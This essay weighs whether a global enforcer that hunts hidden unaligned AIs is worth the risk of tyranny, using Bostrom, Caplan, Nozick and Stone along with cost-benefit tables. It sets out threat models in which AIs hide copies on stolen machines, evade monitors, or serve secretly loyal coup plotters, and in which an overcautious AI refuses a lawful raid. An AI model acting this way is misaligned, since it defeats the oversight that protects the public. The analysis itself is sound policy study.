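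Armies pose a milder version of this problem, since one strong enough to protect a government can also overthrow it. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argued in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) that a grave foreign threat makes soldiers more loyal, because after a coup they would have to face the enemy themselves. An army is riskier when it knows the threat is less serious than the government believes. An enforcer hunting hidden AIs would often be in that position, because it would know far more about the danger than the people it protects.

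### Four possible enforcers

A leading state could start enforcing soonest, because it already has spies, soldiers and advanced AI. Bostrom notes that, for his hypothesis, one superpower would be enough if it could impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. But if that state were the United States, about 96% of the people it policed could not vote in its elections. Other nuclear powers would also have a reason to resist before it became too strong. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, with no country able to veto punishments, but it meant to keep its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

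Members of a coalition can watch one another. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for example, neither the United States nor China could easily turn the inspectors against the other. The two could still act together against everyone else, or each could ignore what the other did to its own dissidents. Mutual oversight also depends on the members being roughly equal in strength. If one member's AI pulled far ahead, that state would lead the coalition and the others could only advise it.

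International bodies have so far been too weak to become tyrants. The IAEA has no soldiers, and Iran could suspend cooperation with it by passing a law. But a strong state can misuse a weak body. In the 1990s American intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military, as American officials told reporters in 1999.

Bostrom suggests that a stronger body could dismantle every state's nuclear weapons and keep its own arsenal in case anyone rebuilt them. That would be close to a world government, which he warns could reduce useful competition between states, seem less legitimate than national governments, and grow sluggish or drift away from the public interest. Above all, it would be a single point of failure, because an ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

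An AI enforcer could examine everyone's data without showing it to a human, and it would have no relatives who could profit from its position. But it might be unaligned itself. Engineers have no reliable way to verify a capable model's goals, and they might be unable to retrain or switch off a model that controlled the police. The other three candidates would probably rely on AI for most of the surveillance, so they would share some of this risk.

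### Ruling without willing helpers

Past rulers needed many people to obey them. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees for a population of 16 million. At that ratio a world police force would need about 46 million full-time staff, not counting informants. Some of the staff would leak secrets, warn friends or refuse orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

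Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials whose refusal used to stop coups. A head of state could openly install AIs that obeyed only him. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him, and if that model helped to build later ones, it could pass on its loyalty. Armies and ministries would then install these models without knowing whom they served. Or a small group could keep the strongest systems to itself and use them to out-plan and out-hack everyone who might object.

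An enforcer would make all three routes easier. It would already have AIs connected to cameras and police, a reason to keep its best systems secret, and legal authority to disarm other people. An attempted coup could also end with an AI in charge, because to keep people from refusing orders, the plotters would have to remove those who might have noticed that the AI was pursuing its own goals.

Evidence from China suggests that surveillance AI helps rulers keep control. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts, including 28,023 public-security contracts with facial-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (an area about the size of a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard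 deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets but is outside police control. They compared how much the weather raised unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition and in places that had bought less. One standard deviation more facial recognition cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, or by about half where agencies had also bought cameras.

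Cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools didn't either, so a general enthusiasm for technology probably doesn't explain the result. After buying AI, police departments also hired fewer officers, and more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small example of the change that worries Davidson and his co-authors.

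The estimate of a quarter has a standard error compatible with anything from about 2% to 54%. Because agencies chose where to buy, some other difference between prefectures could also explain part of the effect. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability comes mainly from AI.

They also found that repression helped the industry. Companies that won security contracts after local unrest produced almost 50% more software two years later and became about three times as likely to start exporting. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import such systems from China, especially in years of unrest. AI imports from the United States did not show the same pattern.

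Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who never protest. In a 2021 paper, the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance, and reported that arrests of activists rose and spending on public services fell. He argues that a government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep everyone else content. These studies mostly concern states that already repressed dissent, so a democracy with strong courts might use the tools differently, although its next government would inherit them too.

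### Whether a tyranny would last

If someone captured the enforcer, the harm would depend on how long they could rule. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to open its economy after Mao. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a book chapter excerpted on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or whether the world was lucky.

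Caplan thinks the weak point of totalitarian states is succession. A totalitarian state that competes with freer ones has to let its future leaders learn from them, or it will fall behind. Some of those future leaders then lose faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to learn from or keep up with, so Caplan sees movement towards one as the great political danger. He sees anything that solves the problem of succession as the great technological danger. An AI enforcer might do that, since it could follow a dead ruler's instructions indefinitely.

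A world government would also have no neighbours to defeat it. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people in less than four years, and its rule ended because Vietnam invaded.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a lasting world tyranny would have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. No past regime came close to doing all of this. But a fully effective enforcer would already have outmatched its competitors and learned to detect resistance, so whoever took control of it would have much less left to do.

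Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, as he reported on Econlib (2008). In his chapter, he also puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall and at 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses. Part of the gap between the two conditional estimates may reflect how the world would come to have one government, since a conqueror is more likely than a federation to be tyrannical.

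He concludes that people who want to unite the world against catastrophe should consider whether unification is the greater threat. He argues in part that doing nothing often works better than people expect. Many countries grew rich gradually without waging war on poverty, while some that waged total war on it starved. That lesson applies less well to a pathogen that could kill nearly everyone, because nobody could learn from the mistake of waiting.

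Critics of Bostrom's paper argue that a surveillance state would make catastrophe more likely, even by his own standard. States have carried out many of history's worst massacres. To stay in control, a world state would have reason to suppress inventions that might strengthen its rivals, while developing the most dangerous weapons and AI for itself. A state that can prevent a disaster may also choose not to. Many governments could end farm subsidies that do more harm than good, but keep them because the farmers who benefit are well organised.

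This is a strong argument against a permanent world police, but Bostrom doesn't recommend one overall. He calls his argument for one a *pro tanto* reason, meaning that other reasons may outweigh it. Its weight depends on how likely his hypothesis is to be true, and he doesn't say whether it outweighs the reasons against. He also accepts that a surveillance system on standby would be a form of "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for someone to activate.

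Bostrom adds that a careful scheme begun in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny, if it kept frightened governments from rushing to build a worse one in a crisis. This possibility is realistic, since the American government hurriedly started several surveillance programmes after the attacks of September 2001. But the builders of a careful scheme can't choose who will run it in thirty years.

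### When policing is worth the risk

An enforcer is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Let *C* be the chance of a catastrophe over some period without an enforcer, counting a catastrophe as the loss of everything. Let *e* be the fraction of that danger the enforcer averts, and *Y* the chance that someone captures it and rules as a tyrant. *L* is the fraction of the future's value that would then be lost, and *k* is the running cost, including lost privacy and mistaken raids. Policing pays if

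*eC* > *YL* + *k*.

If *C* is 10%, *e* is 0.8, *L* is 0.9 and *k* is 1%, the enforcer averts eight percentage points of expected loss. Subtracting *k* leaves seven to weigh against the risk of capture. Dividing 7% by 0.9 gives 7.8%, so policing is worthwhile only if the chance of capture is below about 8%. These numbers are illustrative, and changing any of them can change the limit substantially.

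| Change to the example | Policing pays if the chance of capture is below |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8% |
| Chance of catastrophe is 30% | 26% |
| Better defences cut the chance of catastrophe to 2% | 0.7% |
| Enforcer averts only 30% of the danger | 2.2% |
| Tyranny loses only 30% of the future's value | 23% |
| Running cost is 5% | 3.3% |

If the chance of catastrophe were below 1.25%, even an incorruptible enforcer would do more harm than it prevented. This is another reason to build air filters and repair software first.

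The value of *L* depends mostly on Caplan's question about how long a tyranny would last. Someone who cares mainly about the very long run might estimate that a tyranny that collapsed after fifty years would lose only 5% of the future's value. Policing would then be worthwhile even if capture were certain. People who had to live through those fifty years would reasonably choose a much higher value for *L*.

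It would be hard to show that the chance of capture was below 8%. Adam Przeworski and his colleagues found that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 collapsed between 1950 and 1990, in more than 700 combined years of democracy. By the rule for staged attacks, that record shows only that the annual risk is probably below about 0.4%, which could still add up to a one-in-three chance over a century. To stay below 8% for a century, the annual risk would have to be below about 0.08%. None of those democracies had given its government an enforcer's powers.

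Caplan's guess of 25% for a world with one government is about three times the limit in the example. With that chance of capture, policing would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe without it were above about 29%. The comparison is rough because his estimate covers a far longer period than most estimates of AI risk. It still suggests that a small or moderate danger cannot justify a single world enforcer, and that a much smaller danger would be enough to justify limited policing by several governments.

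### Safeguards and what they cost

Splitting authority among bodies that must all agree makes an enforcer harder to capture but slower to act. Suppose five independent bodies share control, and each has a 10% chance of being run by people who would abuse it. If any one body can order a raid, there is a 41% chance that abusers could order one. If all five must agree, that chance falls to one in 100,000.

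But if each of the five bodies approves a justified raid in time in 99.9% of cases, at least one would fail to approve it in about one case in 200. That is 500 times the miss rate of one in 100,000 that an undefended world might need. The bodies also may not be independent. If they all relied on the same AI for advice, whoever controlled that AI could control them all.

The enforcer could reduce the delay by requiring fewer approvals for actions that are easier to undo. One officer might be allowed to freeze a suspicious program for a day, while deleting it, arresting someone or bombing a building would need all five votes. Even a short freeze can do lasting damage, such as when it hits an opposition party's computers on election day, so the officer would need to answer for it afterwards.

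A narrow mandate limits what the enforcer may look for. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, or that could devastate civilisation. It does not justify searching for tax evasion or unpopular opinions. Enforcers tend to exceed such limits unless someone holds them to account. In 2008, for example, an English council used its legal powers of covert surveillance to follow a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal later ruled this unlawful.

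A narrow mandate weakens containment when the danger changes. If the law names certain pathogens and chips, an unaligned AI can look for a weapon that isn't on the list. Legislators could let the enforcer add items for a few weeks, until they vote on the additions. This would close most of the gap without letting the enforcer set its own mandate.

Some methods of checking for violations can reveal very little else. The FBI collected more than 150,000 phone numbers from mobile-phone masts to find a pair of bank robbers, when it needed only the few numbers that had appeared near several of the banks. In 2014 Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum described a way to find those numbers without exposing the rest. The phone companies encrypt their lists, and several agencies each hold part of the key. Together, the agencies can decrypt only the numbers that appear on all the lists.

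An enforcer could use similar methods to check that a data centre had stayed below a limit on training compute without learning what the owner was training. This would weaken containment little, and owners might be more willing to cooperate if inspections didn't expose their secrets. But these methods work only for violations that someone can define in advance. A computer can test whether a number is on four lists, but nobody has written a comparable test for whether an AI is planning a massacre, so investigators would still have to look at private information to detect dangers of that kind.

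Sunset clauses make a power expire unless legislators renew it. One such clause ended the American programme that collected domestic call records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the law behind it lapsed in June 2015, and Congress passed a replacement that banned bulk collection. The deadline worked because voters knew about the programme and legislators could risk letting the law lapse.

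If the enforcer's powers expire, a stored copy of an unaligned AI can remain on a disk until the searches stop. It would be safer to let only the enforcer's power over people expire and keep permanent rules for chips and DNA orders. A captured enforcer could also invent a threat shortly before each renewal vote, so legislators would need their own evidence.

Outside audits are probably the most worthwhile safeguard against an enforcer abusing its power. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a database of intercepted foreign communications, including a search for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. After the government tightened the rules, the bureau's searches for Americans fell from about three million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022, though one large hacking investigation had inflated the earlier figure.

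Auditors who review raids afterwards hardly slow containment, though each is one more person who might leak the enforcer's methods. But auditors can only report abuse. Someone else must be strong enough to make the enforcer stop, and reliable containment tends to leave nobody that strong.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that outside experts examine the systems for secret loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the strongest models. Refusal would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers used to provide. But a cautious AI might also mistake an urgent, lawful raid for a coup and refuse to help, so the enforcer could fail to stop a dangerous AI. Wider access makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also gives thieves and unaligned AIs more places to steal a dangerous model from.

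A safeguard that weakens containment can still be worth having. Suppose an unrestrained enforcer averts 80% of a 10% danger but has a 10% chance of being captured. With the earlier values for *L* and *k*, the enforcer averts eight percentage points of loss and causes ten. If splitting its authority cut the share averted to 60% and the chance of capture to 3%, it would avert six points and cause 3.7, leaving the public better off even though it stopped fewer attacks.

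## Is a proportional share still worth having if it must be policed?

Even if nobody takes control of the enforcer, policing changes what a holder gets from owning a share. The promise that humans will keep 99% of the world's resources can mean that they will have a certain quantity of resources, be free to use them as they choose, or be safe from the other holders. Policing affects each of these differently.

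### Quantity, freedom and security

Policing does less harm to the size of a share than to its other benefits. If inspections are cheap and everyone pays for them, a country with 2% of the world's land, factories and chips before inspections will still have about 2% afterwards.

Policing does the most damage to freedom. Christiano's version of the ideal is about flexible influence, which people can put to uses they have not thought of yet, but an enforcer has to forbid some uses and watch many others. The burden is uneven, since a shipping company would hardly notice a ban on unlicensed DNA synthesis, while a vaccine laboratory might lose months waiting for permits. It is also hard to measure, because nobody can list the discoveries that a long ban on AI research would prevent.

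Policing is meant to provide security. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, humans get 99% of whatever survives, but that doesn't ensure anything survives. Policing can protect those who hold shares from one another, but it leaves them all exposed to the enforcer.

Suppose that leaving a small unaligned AI alone carries a 10% chance of losing everything. Humans who hold 99% of resources can then expect to keep about 89%. If policing cut the danger to 2% but reduced their share to 98%, they could expect to keep about 96%. They would be better off with policing unless the restrictions made their resources more than about 7% less useful.

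The restrictions would make a share less useful to some people than to others. Someone who wants the future to contain as many happy people as possible might hardly notice them. A religious community that wanted its tiny share in order to be left alone could lose most of what it valued, even if it kept the whole share.

### How policing erodes shares

Policing can also reduce the human share if it slows only human growth. Suppose humans start with 99% and an unaligned AI with 1%, and policing lowers the annual human growth rate by *d* relative to the AI's. After *t* years the human share is 99/(99 + e^(*dt*)).

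| Policing slows human growth by | Human share after a century | Years until the AI holds half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points a year | 98.8% | 2,300 |
| 1 point | 97.3% | 460 |
| 2 points | 93% | 230 |
| 5 points | 40% | 92 |

Two points a year is a heavy burden. If holders reinvest what they earn, it means spending 2% of their wealth on policing every year. The world's wealth is very roughly $500 trillion, so this would cost about $10 trillion a year, or 8% of world GDP. Bostrom's system of wearable cameras would cost $1.16 trillion a year, or about 0.2% of that wealth, the figure in the top row of the table.

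But bans may do far more harm than surveillance. A ban on AI research slows only those who obey it. If better AI would have added five percentage points to humans' annual growth rate, and a hidden AI kept improving itself at that pace, the bottom row would apply. A hidden AI with few chips might not manage this, but it would have an incentive to try.

The length of the competition matters as much as the size of the burden. Christiano expects the competition to be over distant stars in the long run, and once the holders have divided those up, differences in growth may stop mattering. If that took 30 years, a burden of two points a year would reduce humans' share by less than one percentage point. But stored copies of an AI could make policing last much longer, because enforcers may never be sure they have found them all.

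If every holder pays the same fraction of its wealth, shares don't change, even if the loss is large. If everyone paid 2% a year for a century, humans would still own 99%, but each holder would have only about 14% of what it would otherwise have had. On Christiano's view that little is lost by delay on an astronomical timescale, this loss is less serious for the distant future, but it would matter a great deal to the people living through that century.

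Making an unaligned AI pay tax is difficult. An AI with registered property can pay as a company does, but one that is hiding will not declare what it owns. Governments could tax chips and electricity at the point of sale, so that even a hidden buyer pays. If the AI bought 80% of what it used and stole the rest, it would bear 1.6 points of a two-point burden. With the remaining gap of 0.4 points, the AI would take about 1,150 years to reach half of the total.

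Confiscation would close the gap faster. An enforcer that found and seized 2% of the AI's hidden holdings each year would cancel the two-point burden, and one that seized 5% would make the human share grow. The AI's share would then depend on how hard the enforcer searched, which has little to do with the AI's initial share.

The AI could instead offer to come out of hiding and pay its taxes in return for a guarantee that nobody will seize its 1%. But this reverses the commitment problem, because once the AI revealed where it was, only the majority's good faith would protect it.

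### When control of the enforcer decides the outcome

These cases raise a more basic objection, that policing replaces the ideal of proportional shares instead of protecting it. If the majority can inspect and disarm any holder, it can also take what that holder owns. Each party's future then depends on its influence over the enforcer.

Giving each holder votes in proportion to its share would not solve this. Suppose three parties hold 50%, 49% and 1%, and the enforcer acts on any vote of more than half. The other two parties cannot win without the largest, which needs only one of them. The party with 49% therefore has no more power than the party with 1%. The largest party has two-thirds of the voting power and the others have a sixth each, on a standard measure that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954. If one percentage point moves from the middle party to the largest, the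 largest has all the power.

This is bad for small human holders but could be good for an unaligned AI. If humans split into two blocs of 49.5% each, an AI with 1% and a vote could decide which bloc controlled the police. Excluding the AI from the vote would prevent that, but then the AI's share would give it no say over the force that can take the share away.

One reply is that property has always come with limits. Owning a field doesn't entitle a farmer to poison the neighbour's well, but a farmer with two fields is still richer than a farmer with one. If the enforcer applies only general rules of this kind, shares still determine what most people can do.

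That reply is easiest to accept for acts that certainly harm someone, but most of the acts an enforcer would forbid, such as training a large model or keeping an uninspected laboratory, only risk harming someone.

### Nozick on risk and compensation

The philosopher Robert Nozick deals with such cases in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He is a useful guide because he starts from very strong property rights and distrusts the state. He imagines people without a government who hire private agencies to protect them, until one agency becomes the only effective enforcer in its territory. In his account, the agency has only the rights that its clients already had as individuals.

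The agency may stop outsiders from using unreliable methods to punish its clients, but it must then protect those outsiders against its clients, at a reduced price if they can't afford the usual one. By the same reasoning, an enforcer that takes away a small country's means of defending itself owes that country protection.

Nozick admits that a theory of rights has trouble with risk. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, it is hard to say which risks are small enough to ignore, yet a ban on all risks would stop people from driving. Under the principle of compensation he proposes in response, people may forbid an act that might harm them, but they must compensate the person they stop for the disadvantage this causes.

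His example is an epileptic whom the public forbids to drive. The public owes him what he needs to get around, such as taxi fares, minus what he saves by not running a car. But it owes nothing to a man who wants to play Russian roulette on strangers, or to a manufacturer who loses the use of one dangerous process and has other good ways to make a living.

A company that could not train large models, but could profitably use its chips for something else, would probably resemble the manufacturer. Innocent people whom a detector flags have a much better claim to compensation. If the enforcer paid $10,000 to each innocent person it placed under serious restrictions, the 8.3 million false alarms in the earlier example would cost $83 billion, less than 0.1% of world GDP. If it lowered its cut-off until it flagged one person in eight, the payments would exceed $10 trillion. Compensation would therefore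 give an enforcer a strong reason to improve its detectors before flagging more people.

Nozick uses a different test for preemptive attack, which is whether the harm can follow without anybody making another wrong decision. Suppose experts think that a country growing in strength has a 5% chance of conquering its neighbour within ten years, and that another country has begun the countdown on an untested weapon with a 5% chance of conquering the same neighbour. Nozick thinks the neighbour may strike to stop the countdown but may not attack the growing country, although the odds are equal, because the growing country would still have to decide to attack.

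On this test, buying chips is like growing stronger, because the owner would still have to decide to misuse them. Switching on an AI that might escape and kill people without further instructions is more like starting the countdown. An enforcer could therefore ban the most dangerous training runs, but would struggle to justify a limit on owning chips, such as the 16 per unmonitored site in MIRI's draft treaty.

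Nozick treats preventive restraint the same way. The term covers every restriction, from curfews to imprisonment, on people who might later violate others' rights. He thinks such restraint is wrong if the harm depends on a decision the person has not yet made, but that it may be legitimate if the person can no longer decide otherwise and is in effect a mechanism already in motion. An AI that pursues a fixed goal may fit that description better than any human.

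Nozick requires compensation even where restraint is legitimate. He suggests that only a detention centre with resort hotels and recreation might make up for the loss of ordinary life, and that the public would know the compensation was sufficient if people tried to get themselves sent there. He uses the example to show supporters of detention how much they would owe detainees, not to recommend such centres. He concludes that the compensation requirement leaves little room, if any, for legitimate preventive restraint.

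This account has trouble with destruction that is easy to cause, because each act may seem harmless on its own. Suppose a million laboratories each have a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a deadly germ in a given year. The chance that at least one of them will is then 63%. Nozick thinks it would be excessive to forbid every act in such a group, but he also denies that any protection agency has the right to choose who may continue. The laboratories could agree to allocate a limited number of permits at random, but each would do better by staying out of the agreement while the others cut back.

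He also accepts that people who wait for a rival's wrong decision may be too weak to resist when it comes. It may be fair to ask a country to wait when it could lose a province, but it is much harder to ask that of people who could all die. Nozick leaves open whether rights hold even when violating them would prevent a moral catastrophe, and an enforcer would claim to be preventing one.

In a doctoral thesis, *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz (1978) calls Nozick's solution for risky acts "radically mistaken" and blames this on its starting point, a world without government. In an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Nozick's book, the philosopher Eric Mack recalls Nozick's long conversation in the 1960s with the anarchist economist Murray Rothbard. Rothbard held that even a state limited to protecting rights must violate them to exist. In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate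 Conception of the State*, he warns that if fear of other people's risky activities can justify coercion, it can justify any tyranny.

Rothbard's warning applies especially here because almost any laboratory or computer can look risky when destruction is easy. Nozick's account still shows that a share can survive restrictions on its use if the rules are general and the enforcer compensates people for the losses it causes and protects those it disarms. But his account gives the weaker parties no way to make the enforcer keep to those terms.

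### Shares among the stars

Nozick's difficulty with many small risks becomes far worse if holders use their shares to settle other stars. Jordan Stone argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that settling a galaxy would almost inevitably end in its destruction unless an extremely effective government went with the settlers.

Most disasters can't cross the space between stars, so spreading out protects against them. Stone is concerned with the few that might. They include self-replicating machines that attack every civilisation they find, and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If any one settlement could start such a disaster, every new settlement would add to the danger.

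If each of 100 million settlements has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of starting such a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is about 63% within a thousand years and more than 99% within five thousand. A holder of one hundred-millionth of the resources could therefore destroy everyone else's share. Limiting unaligned AI to 1% of the settlements wouldn't help much, because the disaster could also start in the other 99%, which humans and their descendants would run.

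Stone's remedy shows how far policing might have to go. The government would need to travel with the settlers or ahead of them, and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would also have to know every route to such a disaster, observe anyone who took one, and be able to stop them. Stone says these last requirements basically describe God, and admits that the scheme has "very authoritarian vibes".

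Phil Torres had already argued that settling space would lead to catastrophic wars and should be delayed for as long as possible, as the philosopher John Danaher explains in his post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that this picture was largely flawed, and that taking it too seriously could prevent people from flourishing in space. Stone's argument is harder to dismiss because it requires only one accident or one fanatic, not a war.

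The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple model of the trade-off in a comment on Stone's post. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying only itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle the planets that fail. With one planet, the risk of losing everything is about 10% a century. The risk falls to about seven in a million with six planets, then starts to rise, and reaches 63% with a million planets. Under these made-up numbers, a few planets are much safer than either one or a million.

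Other readers thought the danger was avoidable. One expected people to send AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from causing a catastrophe. Another argued that superintelligent AI would probably arrive before settlers reached other stars and would already control the places where a disaster could start. Stone answered that the crucial moment is when the expansion becomes unstoppable, and that a first mission might leave before such an AI existed. A later ship could probably catch up with that mission, but the settlers might refuse to let an AI govern them.

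This reply creates a problem for the proportional-share ideal. The monitors might make settlement safe, but only by always watching how every settler uses their share. They would also have to be aligned, stay aligned for millions of years, and resist any settler who tried to change them.

Another suggestion was that if settlers' ships left in opposite directions at close to the speed of light, they might outrun any disaster that could reach them all. A reader pointed out that speeds don't simply add up. If two ships each leave home at 70% of the speed of light, each sees the other recede at about 94% of it, so a disaster that travels at the speed of light can still catch them. The expansion of the universe would eventually put distant settlements out of each other's reach, but by one estimate in the discussion that would take about 20 billion years.

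The most damaging doubts concern the physics. Stone gave vacuum decay a 50% chance of being possible, based partly on a survey. A commenter noted that the respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could cause vacuum decay. Stone replied that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could cause anything the laws of physics allow. The commenter answered that physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter.

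Stone's conclusion that disaster is nearly certain depends on at least one disaster like vacuum decay being possible. If nobody can cause vacuum decay, a hundred million settlements are no more likely to cause it than one. In a follow-up post, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone puts the chance that these dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, depending on the day. That is a good reason to find out whether they are real before settling the galaxy, but not to build an interstellar police force now, since forecasters Stone cites put the median date of the first interstellar mission at 2248.

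In the follow-up, Stone looks for gentler solutions, reasoning that disaster becomes inevitable only if the settlers are powerful, numerous and free to pursue different goals. Removing any one of these conditions might therefore be enough. Settlers could live in virtual worlds from which they could not affect the physical one. Every star system could run the same AI, though any flaw in that AI would then be everywhere. Or everyone could be barred from owning enough resources to start a disaster, except an enforcer strong enough to uphold the limit. Stone doesn't choose between these plans and thinks working on AI alignment is more useful for now.

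### What could replace the original ideal

The same choices arise on Earth, where holders could keep something close to the proportional-share ideal by amending it.

| Amended ideal | What holders keep | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Shares with built-in monitoring | Their resources and most of their freedom to use them | Privacy, and any assurance that the monitors will stay neutral |
| Shares without dangerous capabilities | Their resources, and privacy in most of their activities | Some research and growth, and the right to arm themselves |
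| No unaligned holders | Humans keep their own shares and gain the AI's | Proportionality, and any chance of a bargain with the AI |

Built-in monitoring preserves the most options, because a holder may do almost anything as long as the monitor can see it. Stone's follow-up quotes a reader's proposal for a milder version, in which the monitor instantly deletes whatever is irrelevant and can only alert others. Because these monitors could not use force themselves, they would be less useful to someone who captured them. But whoever wrote their software would decide what was relevant. An unaligned AI on stolen machines would also not install a monitor, so the enforcer would still have to search for machines without one.

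Removing dangerous capabilities requires less surveillance. The enforcer could control DNA synthesis and the largest training runs and leave most other activities alone. This works only if destruction requires something scarce, and it cannot remove knowledge that an AI already has. A limit on resources would also restrict the largest holders most. If the output of one star were enough to start a galactic disaster, only the enforcer could own a whole star's output, and humans with 99% of the galaxy would have to divide their holdings among many owners who could not pool them.

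Humans who start with a 99% share can gain at most one more percentage point by eliminating every unaligned holder. To do so, the enforcer would have to find the last hidden copy, which would require the most intrusive searches. An AI that knows it will lose everything also has less reason to hold back. Suppose that letting an AI keep a secure 1% share would hold the chance of catastrophe at 5%, while trying to eliminate it would raise that chance to 8%. Humans could expect to keep 94% if they let the AI have its share and 92% if they tried to take it. Trying to eliminate the AI would be better only if it raised the risk by less than about one percentage point, or lowered it.

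This comparison assumes that the AI would keep the deal, which nobody can guarantee. Elimination also requires someone to decide which AIs are unaligned, and a government could call a rival's obedient system unaligned.

How the AI acquired its 1% matters too. In Nozick's theory, people are entitled to what they own only if they acquired it fairly, from nature or from someone else who was entitled to it. An AI running on stolen machines isn't entitled to them, so returning them to their owners doesn't wrong it. Most of the holdings an enforcer would worry about are probably stolen. The case is different if people knowingly gave an AI money or let it earn some, and it later turned out to have goals they would reject. If that AI accepts inspection and has no means of mass destruction, the majority would lose very little by letting it keep its 1%.
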